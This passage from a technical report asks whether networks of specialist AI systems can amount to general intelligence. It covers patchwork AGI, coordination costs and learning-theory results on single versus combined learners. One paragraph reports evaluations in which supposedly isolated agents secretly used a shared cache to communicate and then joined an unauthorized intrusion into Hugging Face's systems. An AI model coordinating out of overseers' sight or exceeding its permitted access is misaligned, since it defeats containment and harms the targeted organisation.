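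Exams are a simpler example. For any exam with fixed questions and definite answers, there is a short program that prints the correct answers. If "some AI system" could mean any possible program, the per-domain definition would have been met for all such exams before anyone had built an AI.

The definition therefore has to count only systems that people can find and use without already knowing the answers. One way to write this is to require a procedure F that takes a description of a domain and, within a fixed budget, returns a system that beats the experts there:

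∃F ∀d Beats(F(d), d).

This is the single-system order, as with the learner in Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Anyone who has F can run it and then run whatever it returns, and the combination behaves as one system. A per-domain claim strong enough to be useful is therefore close to a single-system claim, and the two differ only in the resources F requires and who operates it. If F is a company's research staff, who need a year to build each specialist, few people would call the result one AI system.

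One practical rule is to count a collection as one system if no person chooses the specialist, the evaluator tests the selector along with the specialists, and the selector's mistakes and resource use count toward the result. By this rule, a person who opens one app for chess and another for translation is using two systems, because the person chooses between them.

### From AI services to patchwork AGI

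The engineer K. Eric Drexler made an early case that AI could become general through a collection of specialists. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could reach a superintelligent level and still be safe.

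One service in the model develops new services, which is the role of F in the formula above. Drexler equates general intelligence with a general ability to develop capabilities, so the collection doesn't need a ready-made specialist for every task if it can build one when a new task appears. He expected AI to automate more and more of AI research, which would make building specialists faster and cheaper.

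He also argues that a system made of many agents differs in structure from a single agent and need not pursue any overall goal. It can still count as one system under the definitions, which concern performance, not goals. Comprehensive services could therefore meet the single-system definition without being the unified agent that many writers on superintelligence had in mind.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The post's author had understood Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Many specialists now start from the same foundation model and differ only in their fine-tuning or harness. A legal assistant and a chemistry assistant may be the same model with different instructions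 and tools, and whether they count as one system or two depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) update the idea for AI agents that can use tools and communicate. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. The agents would pass each task to whichever had the best skills or tools for it, and divide up tasks that none could do alone.

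Their example is producing a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes and runs code to analyze trends, and a coordinating agent turns the results into a summary. The coordinator does much more than a selector that makes a single choice, because it has to plan the work and combine the results.

Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favor networks of specialists, since a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. How soon such a network becomes generally capable would depend on transaction costs, meaning the trouble and expense of connecting agents and putting them to work. High costs would keep the network sparse and delay general capability. Shared communication standards could reduce these costs to almost nothing, and a better coordinating program could then suddenly make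 the network general, even if no individual agent had improved.

If AGI emerged from a network of agents, it would be hard to notice, because tests of individual agents would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of domains. They also allow a weaker form of patchwork AGI, in which the network hires people for narrow or physical tasks but sets the objectives itself. Under either definition in this report, an evaluator would have to exclude any domain where the network succeeded because of a hired person's skill.

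### What coordination costs

The hypothesis leaves open how large a network can grow before the burden of coordination outweighs the benefits. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of this that distinguishes competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a group works as it grows.

In an example from Imas and colleagues, a coder has a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer has the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its two average skills, which stays low if either skill is low. A coder or writer alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence".

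For a team of m members with competence L and average coordination c, output per member is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1).

The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the team grows. The third is the loss from coordination, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per member is highest at a team size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best team size is six. The example also has two coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 in both tasks but a c of 0.97.

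| Arrangement | People | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams of coders and writers | 12 | 59.5 |
| One mixed team | 12 | 158.9 |
| Two mixed teams of six | 12 | 165.3 |
| One mixed team with both coordinators | 14 | 175.7 |
| Two mixed teams of seven, each with a coordinator | 14 | 182.0 |

Mixing the specialists nearly triples output, but splitting them into two teams works better than putting them all in one. Adding the coordinators raises total output by about 17 units, even though they would come last in any individual test. A selector could be just as easy to undervalue, because it may have no skill in any domain and still determine how well the whole bundle performs.

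If c rises above 1, coordination no longer limits team size, and a larger team always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues think AI might eventually reach this point because copies of an AI can pass their complete working state to each other, whereas people have to summarize. They present their model as a set of scenarios, not a forecast, and admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc.

The evidence they cite suggests that current AI is well short of this. In 2025 studies, teams of language-model agents failed 41 to 87 percent of benchmark tasks, and adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. Newer models may do better, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10 percent of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time.

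Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared software cache and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By then, the evaluators needed to assess the agents as a group, even though they had set them up as separate agents.

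Copies of the same model are the easiest agents to coordinate, but they have the same strengths and weaknesses, so combining them fills few gaps. Specialists with different strengths can fill each other's gaps, but they are less likely to share a format, a memory or a way of describing the problem. Specialists adapted from one foundation model may be a reasonable compromise, though they could all fail in a domain where the original model was weak.

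### Whether a bundle of skills is general intelligence

Some researchers would deny that even a well-coordinated bundle is generally intelligent. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that covering more tasks produces only "broader narrow intelligence". According to Kriuk, moving from narrow to general intelligence also requires a system to adapt to a new task without a person redesigning or retuning it, and to change its own structure to suit the problem. For example, a large language model remains a language model even when a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, would suit the problem better.

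Kriuk criticizes the scaling of single models, but the first requirement is even harder for a bundle of fixed specialists to meet. When a task falls outside all of their domains, the selector has no suitable specialist to choose, and a person has to build another. The second requirement is easier to meet, since a bundle can contain both a language model and a decision tree and switch between them.

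In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) accepts that a store of learned patterns is not generally intelligent, but argues that adding a control layer can make it so. This layer would select the relevant patterns, check whether the reasoning supports the answer, remember earlier commitments and decide when to stop or refuse. Chang compares it to human deliberation, which also works by organizing fast, specialized processes that people are mostly unaware of.

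Chang shows that a little context can change which pattern a model uses. After seeing two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, every frontier model tested answered "8 − 3" with 11 instead of 5. This supports the claim that models can select among skills they already have. It is weak evidence about how they handle unfamiliar tasks, because the models could already add.

Kriuk and Chang disagree mainly about what happens when no stored skill fits the task. If the list of domains is fixed, a bundle with a good enough selector can meet the single-system definition, whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent. If evaluators can add domains after the bundle is complete, it needs both a selector and something like Drexler's development service, which can learn the new domains without human help.

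## Can one learner match the best specialist on every task?

If a bundle of specialists has to handle new domains, it also needs something that can learn them, such as the development service in Drexler's model. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples, has exact results on whether one learning procedure could learn every possible task.

Suppose a chemist wants a program that predicts whether a compound dissolves in water. Learning theory describes the problem in these terms:

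- A *rule*, or hypothesis, labels every compound as soluble or insoluble. The rule with the correct labels is the *target*, and a *hypothesis class* is a set of rules that may contain it.
- The *data distribution* gives the probability of encountering each compound, both in training and afterward.
- A *learner* is a procedure that receives m compounds drawn from the distribution, with their correct labels, and returns a rule.
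- The *error rate* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a compound drawn from the same distribution.

A task consists of a target and a distribution. One learner may return a different rule for each task, just as Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) may produce a different trained system for each.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

No learner succeeds on every possible task, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, used a computer to check the proof of a textbook version. For any learner and any sample size less than half the number of possible cases, there is a task with two labels on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has at least a one in seven chance of returning a rule with an error rate above 1/8. A learner that ignores its examples and always returns that error-free rule would succeed on the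 same task.

The proof averages over all possible labelings:

1. Choose 2m cases, make them equally likely, and consider every way of labeling them.
2. The learner receives only m examples, so at least half of the cases remain unseen. For any unseen case, sort the labelings into pairs that differ only on that case. Both labelings in a pair produce the same training examples, so the learner returns the same rule for both and mislabels the case under exactly one of them.
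3. The learner's error rate therefore averages 1/2 on the unseen cases, and at least 1/4 on all the cases together.
4. At least one labeling must be as bad as this average. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, one that averages at least 1/4 must be above 1/8 at least a seventh of the time.

With m = 2, there are four compounds. Suppose the learner has seen that compounds 1 and 2 are soluble, and it returns a rule that labels 3 and 4 soluble as well. Four labelings fit what it has seen:

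| Compound 3 | Compound 4 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| soluble | soluble | 0 |
| soluble | insoluble | 1 |
| insoluble | soluble | 1 |
| insoluble | insoluble | 2 |

The average is one error in four compounds, or 25 percent. Any other rule would have the same four error counts in a different order.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. Most people would answer 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers.

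The theorem implies that no single learner succeeds on every task, although each task has some learner that succeeds on it. It therefore allows a different system for each domain but rules out one system for all of them. The per-domain result is trivial, however, because the successful learner can have the answers built in, like a program that prints the answers to a fixed exam.

The theorem also doesn't favor specialists in general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes David Wolpert's 1996 version, in which every learner, including a specialist, averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen cases across all two-label problems. A specialist does better on its own task only if its design already contains some correct information about that task.

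### When does the sample size have to be fixed?

By the no-free-lunch theorem, for any learner and any fixed sample size, there is a task on which the learner fails with that many examples. Other guarantees are possible if the sample size can depend on the task.

Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ the tolerable chance that training fails to achieve it, such as 5 percent and 1 percent. Let Learns(A, m, h, D) mean that if learner A receives m or more examples from distribution D, labeled by target h, it has a chance of at least 1 − δ of returning a rule with an error rate of at most ε. For any given ε and δ, the three standard guarantees place m differently:

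| Guarantee | Condition | Sample size may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | ∃A ∃m ∀h ∀D Learns(A, m, h, D) | neither target nor distribution |
| Non-uniform learning | ∃A ∀h ∃m ∀D Learns(A, m, h, D) | the target |
| Consistency | ∃A ∀h ∀D ∃m Learns(A, m, h, D) | the target and the distribution |

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. PAC learning is a uniform guarantee because one sample size works for every target in the class and every distribution. PAC learning implies non-uniform learning, which implies consistency.

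All three conditions begin with "there is a learner", so the same learner has to serve every target. The conditions differ only in what the sample size may depend on. A non-uniform guarantee is therefore much stronger than a per-domain claim, which would put "there is a learner" after "for every target" and allow a different learner for each target.

Any finite hypothesis class is PAC learnable. If the class contains the target, the learner can return any rule that fits all the examples, and a sufficient sample size is

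m = ln(number of rules / δ) / ε, rounded up.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a class of 1,000 rules needs 231 examples, and a class of a million rules needs 369, only 138 more.

An infinite class can be non-uniformly learnable without being PAC learnable. Suppose a reaction works only at certain temperatures, and the learner has to predict whether it will work at temperature x. A polynomial classifier predicts "yes" where some polynomial p(x) is positive and "no" elsewhere. If the reaction works in a single range, such as 40 to 60 degrees, a polynomial of degree 2 can describe that range. Ten separate ranges require degree 20, because the polynomial has to change sign 20 times.

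Polynomials of degree at most n can label any n + 1 temperatures in every possible pattern, but no more than that. This maximum is called the class's VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A two-label class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, so for each fixed degree, one sample size works for every target in the class.

If the degree has no limit, no sample size is enough for every target. For instance, 1,000 examples are too few for some targets, because polynomials of degree 1,999 can label 2,000 temperatures in every pattern, so the no-free-lunch proof applies. But one learner can handle every polynomial if it balances the fit to the data against the degree. It doesn't need to know the degree beforehand, though it needs more data for a target of degree 20 than for one of degree 2.

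For this class, a general learner can nearly match a specialist that knows the degree, because it needs surprisingly few extra examples. In the standard bounds, the sample size for a known degree n grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of extra examples needed when the degree is unknown grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from degree 20 to degree 2,000 multiplies the first number by almost 100 but only slightly more than doubles the second.

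Consistency is a much weaker requirement, and a learner that only memorizes can meet it. Suppose such a learner is given compounds from an endless numbered list, repeats the label of any compound it has seen, and labels every other compound "insoluble". With enough examples, its error rate falls below any chosen level, for any target and any distribution. The number needed depends on how widely the distribution spreads. If ten compounds are equally likely, 29 examples reduce the expected share of unseen cases to below 5 percent. With a million equally likely compounds, the same reduction takes about three million examples.

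The memorizer doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem guarantees that for any given sample size, there is some distribution on which the memorizer does badly. Consistency only requires that on each fixed distribution, its error approaches the best possible as the sample grows.

For an evaluator, the difference matters most when a learner fails. Suppose a developer's system has not mastered tax law after 100,000 examples. If the developer promised that 50,000 would be enough for any domain, the failure is strong evidence against that promise. If the developer promised only that some finite number would be enough for each domain, the developer can reply that tax law needs more. No amount of failure would refute this weaker promise, and the evaluator could not know in advance how much data to provide.

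Success is easier to establish, because an evaluator can test the finished rule on new cases whichever guarantee the learner has. A non-uniform learner can also bound the error rate of the rule it returns, using the rule's complexity and its fit to the examples. Consistency alone provides no such bound. SAI's definition has the non-uniform order, with training time in place of sample size, so a system's failure to learn a task within a month would not refute the claim that it is SAI.

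### Which tasks can one learner cover?

The polynomial example illustrates a general theorem. A class of two-label rules is non-uniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of PAC-learnable classes. "Countable" means that the classes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends, just as classes of polynomials can be numbered by degree.

Structural risk minimization turns a list of classes into a learner, which chooses the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that increases for classes further down the list. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, the learner divides δ among the infinitely many classes. For example, it can give about 61 percent of δ to the first class, 15 percent to the second, 7 percent to the third and ever smaller shares to the rest.

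We can turn a non-uniform learner into a list of classes by fixing ε and δ at small values and letting class n contain every target for which n examples are enough. Every target needs only finitely many examples, so it appears in some class on the list. Because the same sample size works for every target in class n, the no-free-lunch argument implies that the class has finite VC dimension and is PAC learnable.

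The class of all possible labelings of an endless series of compounds has no such list, so no learner can learn it non-uniformly, although the memorizer is consistent on it.

In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) proves a similar theorem for a learner that never stops learning. The target is fixed at the start, and the learner then receives an endless sequence of cases, predicting each label before seeing the correct one. Lu asks whether the learner can make only a finite number of mistakes, as a physicist might hope to do while searching for a law of nature. As before, the limit on mistakes can be the same for all targets or different for each.

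A limit on mistakes for each target is possible exactly when the class is a countable union of classes that each have a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee when an opponent chooses the cases. The condition is the same whether an opponent chooses the cases or they come at random from a fixed distribution. Earlier theory had shown only that such limits are possible when the class has countably many rules.

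Lu's learner works like a selector with feedback. It runs one sub-learner for each class on the list and counts the mistakes each would have made. For each new case, it follows the sub-learner whose mistake count plus position on the list is lowest. If the target is in class k, which has Littlestone dimension d, the learner makes at most (d + k)² mistakes. For example, if the target is in the third class and that class has dimension 4, the learner makes at most 49 mistakes.

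The theorem shows that a selector doesn't need to be told which specialist is right if it learns the correct answer after every attempt. But a selector for language models usually has to choose without that feedback, and it can't run an infinite list of specialists.

Eventually making no more mistakes is harder than reaching a low error rate. For example, a rule might label a number "yes" if it is below some cutoff. If the cutoff can be any real number, 106 random examples are enough to get the error rate down to 5% or less with at least 99% probability (PAC learning with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01), but no learner is guaranteed to make only finitely many mistakes. If the cutoff must be a fraction of whole numbers, a learner can have this guarantee, because such fractions can be listed and tried in order. The number of mistakes it makes depends on the cutoff's position in the list.

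These theorems cover the number of examples and mistakes but not computing time. All possible computer programs can be listed, so in principle one learner can make only finitely many mistakes on any target that a program can compute. No computer can run that learner, because for any learning program there is another program that runs a copy of it and always gives the opposite label. If that second program is the target, the learning program gets every label wrong.

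Even a finite search can be impractical. A learner needs only thousands of examples to choose the best program of up to 1,000 bits, within ordinary error tolerances, but checking the programs one by one would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

### Do real tasks share a simple structure?

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem to support their view that a general system with finite resources can't match specialists. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a model on several tasks at once makes it worse at some of them. Majumdar also uses the theorem to argue against defining AGI as the ability to learn any task.

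The argument works against a definition that covers every possible task, but it is much weaker against one that covers a list of human professions, because the list is finite and professions have much in common. A lawyer and a chemist both need language, arithmetic and planning. Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that a general system might match a specialist by developing specialized parts and sending each query to the right one. It would still count as a single system if no person had to choose which part to use.

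Goldblum and colleagues reject the theorem as an argument for specialized learners. They point out that it treats every labeling as equally likely, whereas real data have far more structure than random data. They measure structure with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data in a fixed programming language. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin flips almost certainly takes a program about as long as the full list. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

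This leads to another no-free-lunch theorem. If there are enough random labels, then with high probability no classifier of limited size can fit them much better than chance. Real labels, unlike random ones, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to help compress the labels of many tabular and image datasets to well below their original size.

The same bias toward simplicity can help on data that a network's designers never had in mind. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Image-recognition networks trained on these meaningless pictures still predicted the labels well. A bound based on simplicity explained most of this performance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

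true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the complexity of the network's rule in bits and n is the number of examples. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, a rule of 1,000 bits has a true error at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. For a rule of 100,000 bits, the margin is 59 points, which is useless for a two-label problem.

Language models showed the same bias toward simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences with longer formulas, and even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

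Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that automatic selection needs little data. If someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 labeled examples and chose the best, they could be 99 percent confident that its error on new cases would be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error on those examples. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. A selector that has labeled examples from a domain therefore mainly needs computing power to find a good specialist for the whole domain.

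This is good evidence that one learner can do better than chance on many unrelated tasks, but weaker evidence that it can match the best specialist on each, because the main comparisons were with random data and chance performance. People had also collected the datasets for machine learning, presumably because they expected the labels to be predictable, so a domain with little shared structure would be less likely to be included.

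A deeper problem is that simplicity depends on the language. In the example with 19 inputs, Ebtekar and colleagues compare f(x) = x with

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where both functions keep only the remainder after division by 19. Both fit all three observations, but f predicts 0 for the input 0 and g predicts 9. Most people find f simpler, but in a language with a short name for g and a long description of f, g would be the simpler function.

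Past success can't justify the preference by logic alone either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the no-free-lunch theorem to whole tasks instead of single cases, and find that past tasks place no logical restriction on the next one. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Every day, an input arrives and only the creatures that respond with f(x) = x survive. If the original population contains all possible functions in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can favor simple functions only if they were more common at the start.

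Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless defend a general learner, Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Its guarantee is stated in terms of log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when a predictor gave probability p to what happened. The loss is one bit for a 50% forecast of a yes-or-no event and zero for a forecast that was certain and correct.

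If a specialist has weight w in the combination, the combination's total loss exceeds the specialist's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, whatever the data. For a specialist with a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. This could be the whole difference between perfect forecasts and coin flips over ten predictions, but over 10,000 predictions it is an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

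One learner can therefore nearly match every specialist in the long run, but no single limit on a specialist's lead holds for all of them. The weights can't add up to more than 1, so with infinitely many specialists they must shrink toward zero. A specialist whose program contains a lot of background knowledge has a low weight and can stay ahead for a long time. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that its lead depends on information about the data that the general learner lacks. Giving the general learner the same papers, software and datasets should therefore reduce the lead.

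No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether it is the right ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that modern AI systems, including networks trained on the output of random programs, roughly approximate it. Goldblum and colleagues caution that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalize well.

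The single-system definition requires a system to beat human experts, not to match the best specialist program. Human experts also learn from a limited number of examples, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standards of computers. A general system could therefore beat Carlsen and still lose every game to the best chess program.

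The specialist's lead matters more if the human experts have the same tools as the AI system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. If those tools include a specialist program that is better than the general system, the general system has to use it too, or it will lose to any human who copies the program's answers.

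## If each class of tasks has a learner, does one learner handle them all?

Suppose one learner can handle every task in class A, and another can handle every task in class B. If each task came labeled with its class, a selector could combine the two learners by sending each task to the right one. In learning theory, however, a task arrives only as a stream of examples, and those examples need not reveal its class.

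The *union* of two classes of tasks, A and B, contains every task in either class. Learnability is *closed under unions* if a single learner can handle the union whenever A and B each have a learner. Inferring "one learner handles both classes" from "each class has a learner" switches the order of the quantifiers, and whether that is valid depends on the model of learning.

### PAC learning

PAC learning requires one sample size to be enough for every target in a class. If each of a finite number of classes is PAC learnable, so is their union. The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class's rules can label in every possible pattern. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

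For the union of two classes,

VC(A ∪ B) ≤ VC(A) + VC(B) + 1.

The bound comes from counting patterns. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension 1, such as the rules that label a compound soluble if its molecular weight is below some cutoff, can label four cases in at most 1 + 4 = 5 patterns. Two such classes together produce at most 10 of the 16 possible patterns, so their union has a VC dimension below 4. By the same count, a union of 1,000 classes, each of VC dimension 10, has a VC dimension of at most 40. The argument doesn't work for infinitely many classes, as in the example of polynomials of unlimited degree.

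A learner for the union can use the two original learners without changing them:

1. Set aside some of the labeled examples.
2. Train both learners on the rest, which produces two rules.
3. Test both rules on the examples set aside, and return the rule with fewer errors.

The target is in A or B, so at least one learner can handle the task and will probably return a good rule. If the other rule is terrible, it will make many errors on the held-out examples, which come from the same distribution as future cases. Comparing the two rules this way needs little data, as Goldblum and colleagues' calculation for 100 million models showed. The chosen rule may come from the learner whose class doesn't contain the target, but that doesn't matter if the rule's error rate is low.

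### Valiant's original model

Held-out data can expose a bad rule only if the examples include both labels. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, usually credited with introducing PAC learning, described a different model. Valiant's learner sees only positive examples, such as soluble compounds, but can also ask whether any particular compound is soluble. It must return a rule that covers nearly all the soluble compounds it is likely to meet and never labels an insoluble compound soluble.

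Comparing two rules on held-out examples doesn't work here, because a rule that labels everything soluble would get a perfect score. Hanneke and colleagues still prove that if two classes are each learnable in Valiant's model, their union is too. Their proof covers cases described by d yes-or-no features, where the number of examples and questions may grow only polynomially with d.

They first show that a class is learnable exactly when a short series of questions can certify any set of positive examples. Once the learner has the answers, every rule in the class that fits them must label all the examples "yes". Each question can depend on the answers to earlier ones. The learner for the union then works as follows:

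1. Ask the questions for class A, and collect the compounds that every remaining rule in A labels soluble. Do the same for class B.
2. If no rule in a class fits the answers, or if its collection omits any of the examples, discard that class, because it can't contain the target.
3. Return the compounds that appear in every remaining collection.

If the target is in A, it is one of A's remaining rules, so every compound in A's collection is soluble. The collection also includes all the examples. If B hasn't been ruled out either, taking the overlap of the two collections may remove some compounds, but it can't remove an example or add an insoluble compound. With enough examples, a set that covers all of them also covers nearly all future cases. The learner may never find out which class the target was in. The number of questions it needs is at most the sum for the two classes.

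### Identification in the limit

In E. Mark Gold's 1967 model, the learner must find an exact answer but gets unlimited data. The target is a computable function f from whole numbers to whole numbers. The learner sees f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and after each value it guesses a program. It *identifies f in the limit* if its guesses eventually settle on a single program that computes f without errors. When this happens can differ from function to function (Zeugmann and Zilles 2007, *Learning Recursive Functions*). The learner doesn't have to know when it has settled.

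Two classes that are each easy to identify turn out to have no common learner:

- *Almost-everywhere-zero functions* have only finitely many nonzero values, such as 3, 1, 4, 0, 0, 0 and zeros forever after. A learner can always guess that the remaining values are zero. After the last nonzero value, it is right forever.
- *Self-describing functions* start with the number of a program that computes them, given some fixed numbering of all programs. If program 17 outputs 17, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, its function is self-describing. A learner can read the first value, guess that program and ignore everything else.

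The second class is larger than it looks. Zeugmann and Zilles show that we can turn any computable function into a self-describing one by putting a suitable number in front of its values.

Blum and Blum (1975), in *Toward a Mathematical Theory of Inductive Inference*, proved the "non-union theorem", which states that identification in the limit is not closed under unions. Balbach (2026), in *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*, gives a computer-checked proof for the two classes above:

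1. Suppose a learner M identifies every function in both classes. Write a program that starts its output with some number j.
2. Let the program add zeros to its output and compute what M would guess after each one. Continue until one of M's guesses predicts that the next value is zero. This must happen eventually, because the output so far followed by zeros forever is an almost-everywhere-zero function, which M identifies.
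3. Output a 1 instead, so that M's guess is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever. M makes infinitely many wrong guesses, so it never settles on a correct program.
5. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can make use of its own number, so let j be that number. The function is now self-describing, and M should have identified it. This contradiction shows that M can't exist.

If j is 17, for example, the output might start 17, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. M had predicted 0 at both positions where a 1 appears.

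A selector that chooses between the two original learners can't combine them into one that handles both classes. No finite stretch of data rules out the almost-everywhere-zero class, because the remaining values could all be zero. The selector could try to rule out the self-describing class by running program 17 and looking for a value that disagrees with the data. But program 17 might take a very long time to produce its next value, or never produce one, and no algorithm can always tell which. If the selector stops waiting too soon, it abandons the right program, but if it never stops, it can remain stuck on the wrong one. Any computable rule for when to stop waiting fails on some function in the union.

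If the selector could solve the halting problem, it could keep guessing program 17 until it found a wrong or missing value, and then switch to the other learner. It would make this switch at most once. The obstacle for this pair is therefore a limit on computation, not a lack of data.

Two learnable classes can also have a union that no single learner handles without using self-describing functions, which may seem like a trick because real tasks don't begin with their own solution. Belanger, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learnability and Positive Equivalence Relations*, credit Gold with a similar result for languages, where the learner has to identify a set from its members alone. Let class A contain every finite set of whole numbers, and let class B contain only the set of all whole numbers. One learner can handle A by guessing exactly the numbers it has seen, and another can handle B by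 always guessing the set of all whole numbers.

An opponent can defeat a common learner by showing it 0 repeatedly until it guesses the set {0}, then adding 1 until it guesses {0, 1}, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on that finite set. If it makes them all, the opponent eventually shows it every whole number, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on the set of all whole numbers.

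One learner can handle the union of some large classes of functions. Suppose one program can list programs for all the functions in A, another can do the same for B, and every listed program always produces a value. A learner can then alternate between the two lists and guess the first program that fits the data. Zeugmann and Zilles note that this method covers all primitive recursive functions, which include most functions people use in practice. The almost-everywhere-zero functions have such a list, but the self-describing functions do not.

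### Teams of learners

A set of specialists corresponds formally to a team of learners, which Smith (1982) studied in *The power of pluralism for automatic program synthesis*. In the simplest case, a team succeeds on a function if at least one member identifies it. Nobody has to know which member that is, and *Aggregating Inductive Expertise* notes that the team doesn't have to combine its members' answers. The learner for almost-everywhere-zero functions and the learner for self-describing functions therefore succeed as a team on the union of the two classes, even though no single learner can identify every function in it.

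A team of learners succeeds if, for each function, at least one member learns it. The successful member can be different for each function, so team success has the same logical structure as the per-domain definition, with learners in place of systems. The "oracle" score for routers uses the same criterion.

A team can always be turned into one learner that picks a team member at random at the start and imitates it, according to Ambainis in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*. If, for each function, at least r of the team's s members succeed, this learner succeeds with a probability of at least r/s, which is 1/2 for the two learners above.

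Pitt (1989) proved in *Probabilistic inductive inference* that teams and random learners have essentially the same power for identification in the limit. If a random learner has more than a 1/2 chance of identifying each function in a class, then some learner without randomness identifies them all. No such learner exists for the union of the two classes, so no random learner can guarantee more than a 1/2 chance of identifying each function in it. Choosing between the two specialists by coin flip achieves this 1/2 chance, which is the best guarantee any selector can give.

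In *finite learning*, where a learner can make only one guess, the number of specialists can matter as well as the share that must succeed. Ambainis describes a class of functions that a team of four can learn with at least two members succeeding on each function. No team of two can learn it with at least one member succeeding on each function, although half the team must succeed in both cases.

### Language generation

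Language models produce new text without having to identify a rule that describes all valid text. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a model of this task in 2024. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) describes it as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a collection that the generator knows. The adversary reveals the strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one. After each string, the generator has to output one that the adversary hasn't shown yet. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the language.

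This is much easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator exists for every countable collection, whereas identification is impossible for most interesting collections. There are three versions of the guarantee:

- In *uniform generation*, one number of examples is enough for every language in the collection.
- In *non-uniform generation*, the number may depend on the language but not on the order of the examples.
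- In *generation in the limit*, the number may depend on both.

If two collections each allow uniform generation, their union always allows generation in the limit, though it may not allow non-uniform generation. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, proved that two collections can each allow non-uniform generation and yet have a union that doesn't allow generation at all. In their example, the "strings" are positive and negative integers:

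- Each language in collection A contains all but finitely many of the negative integers and omits infinitely many positive ones.
- Each language in collection B contains all but finitely many of the positive integers and omits infinitely many negative ones.

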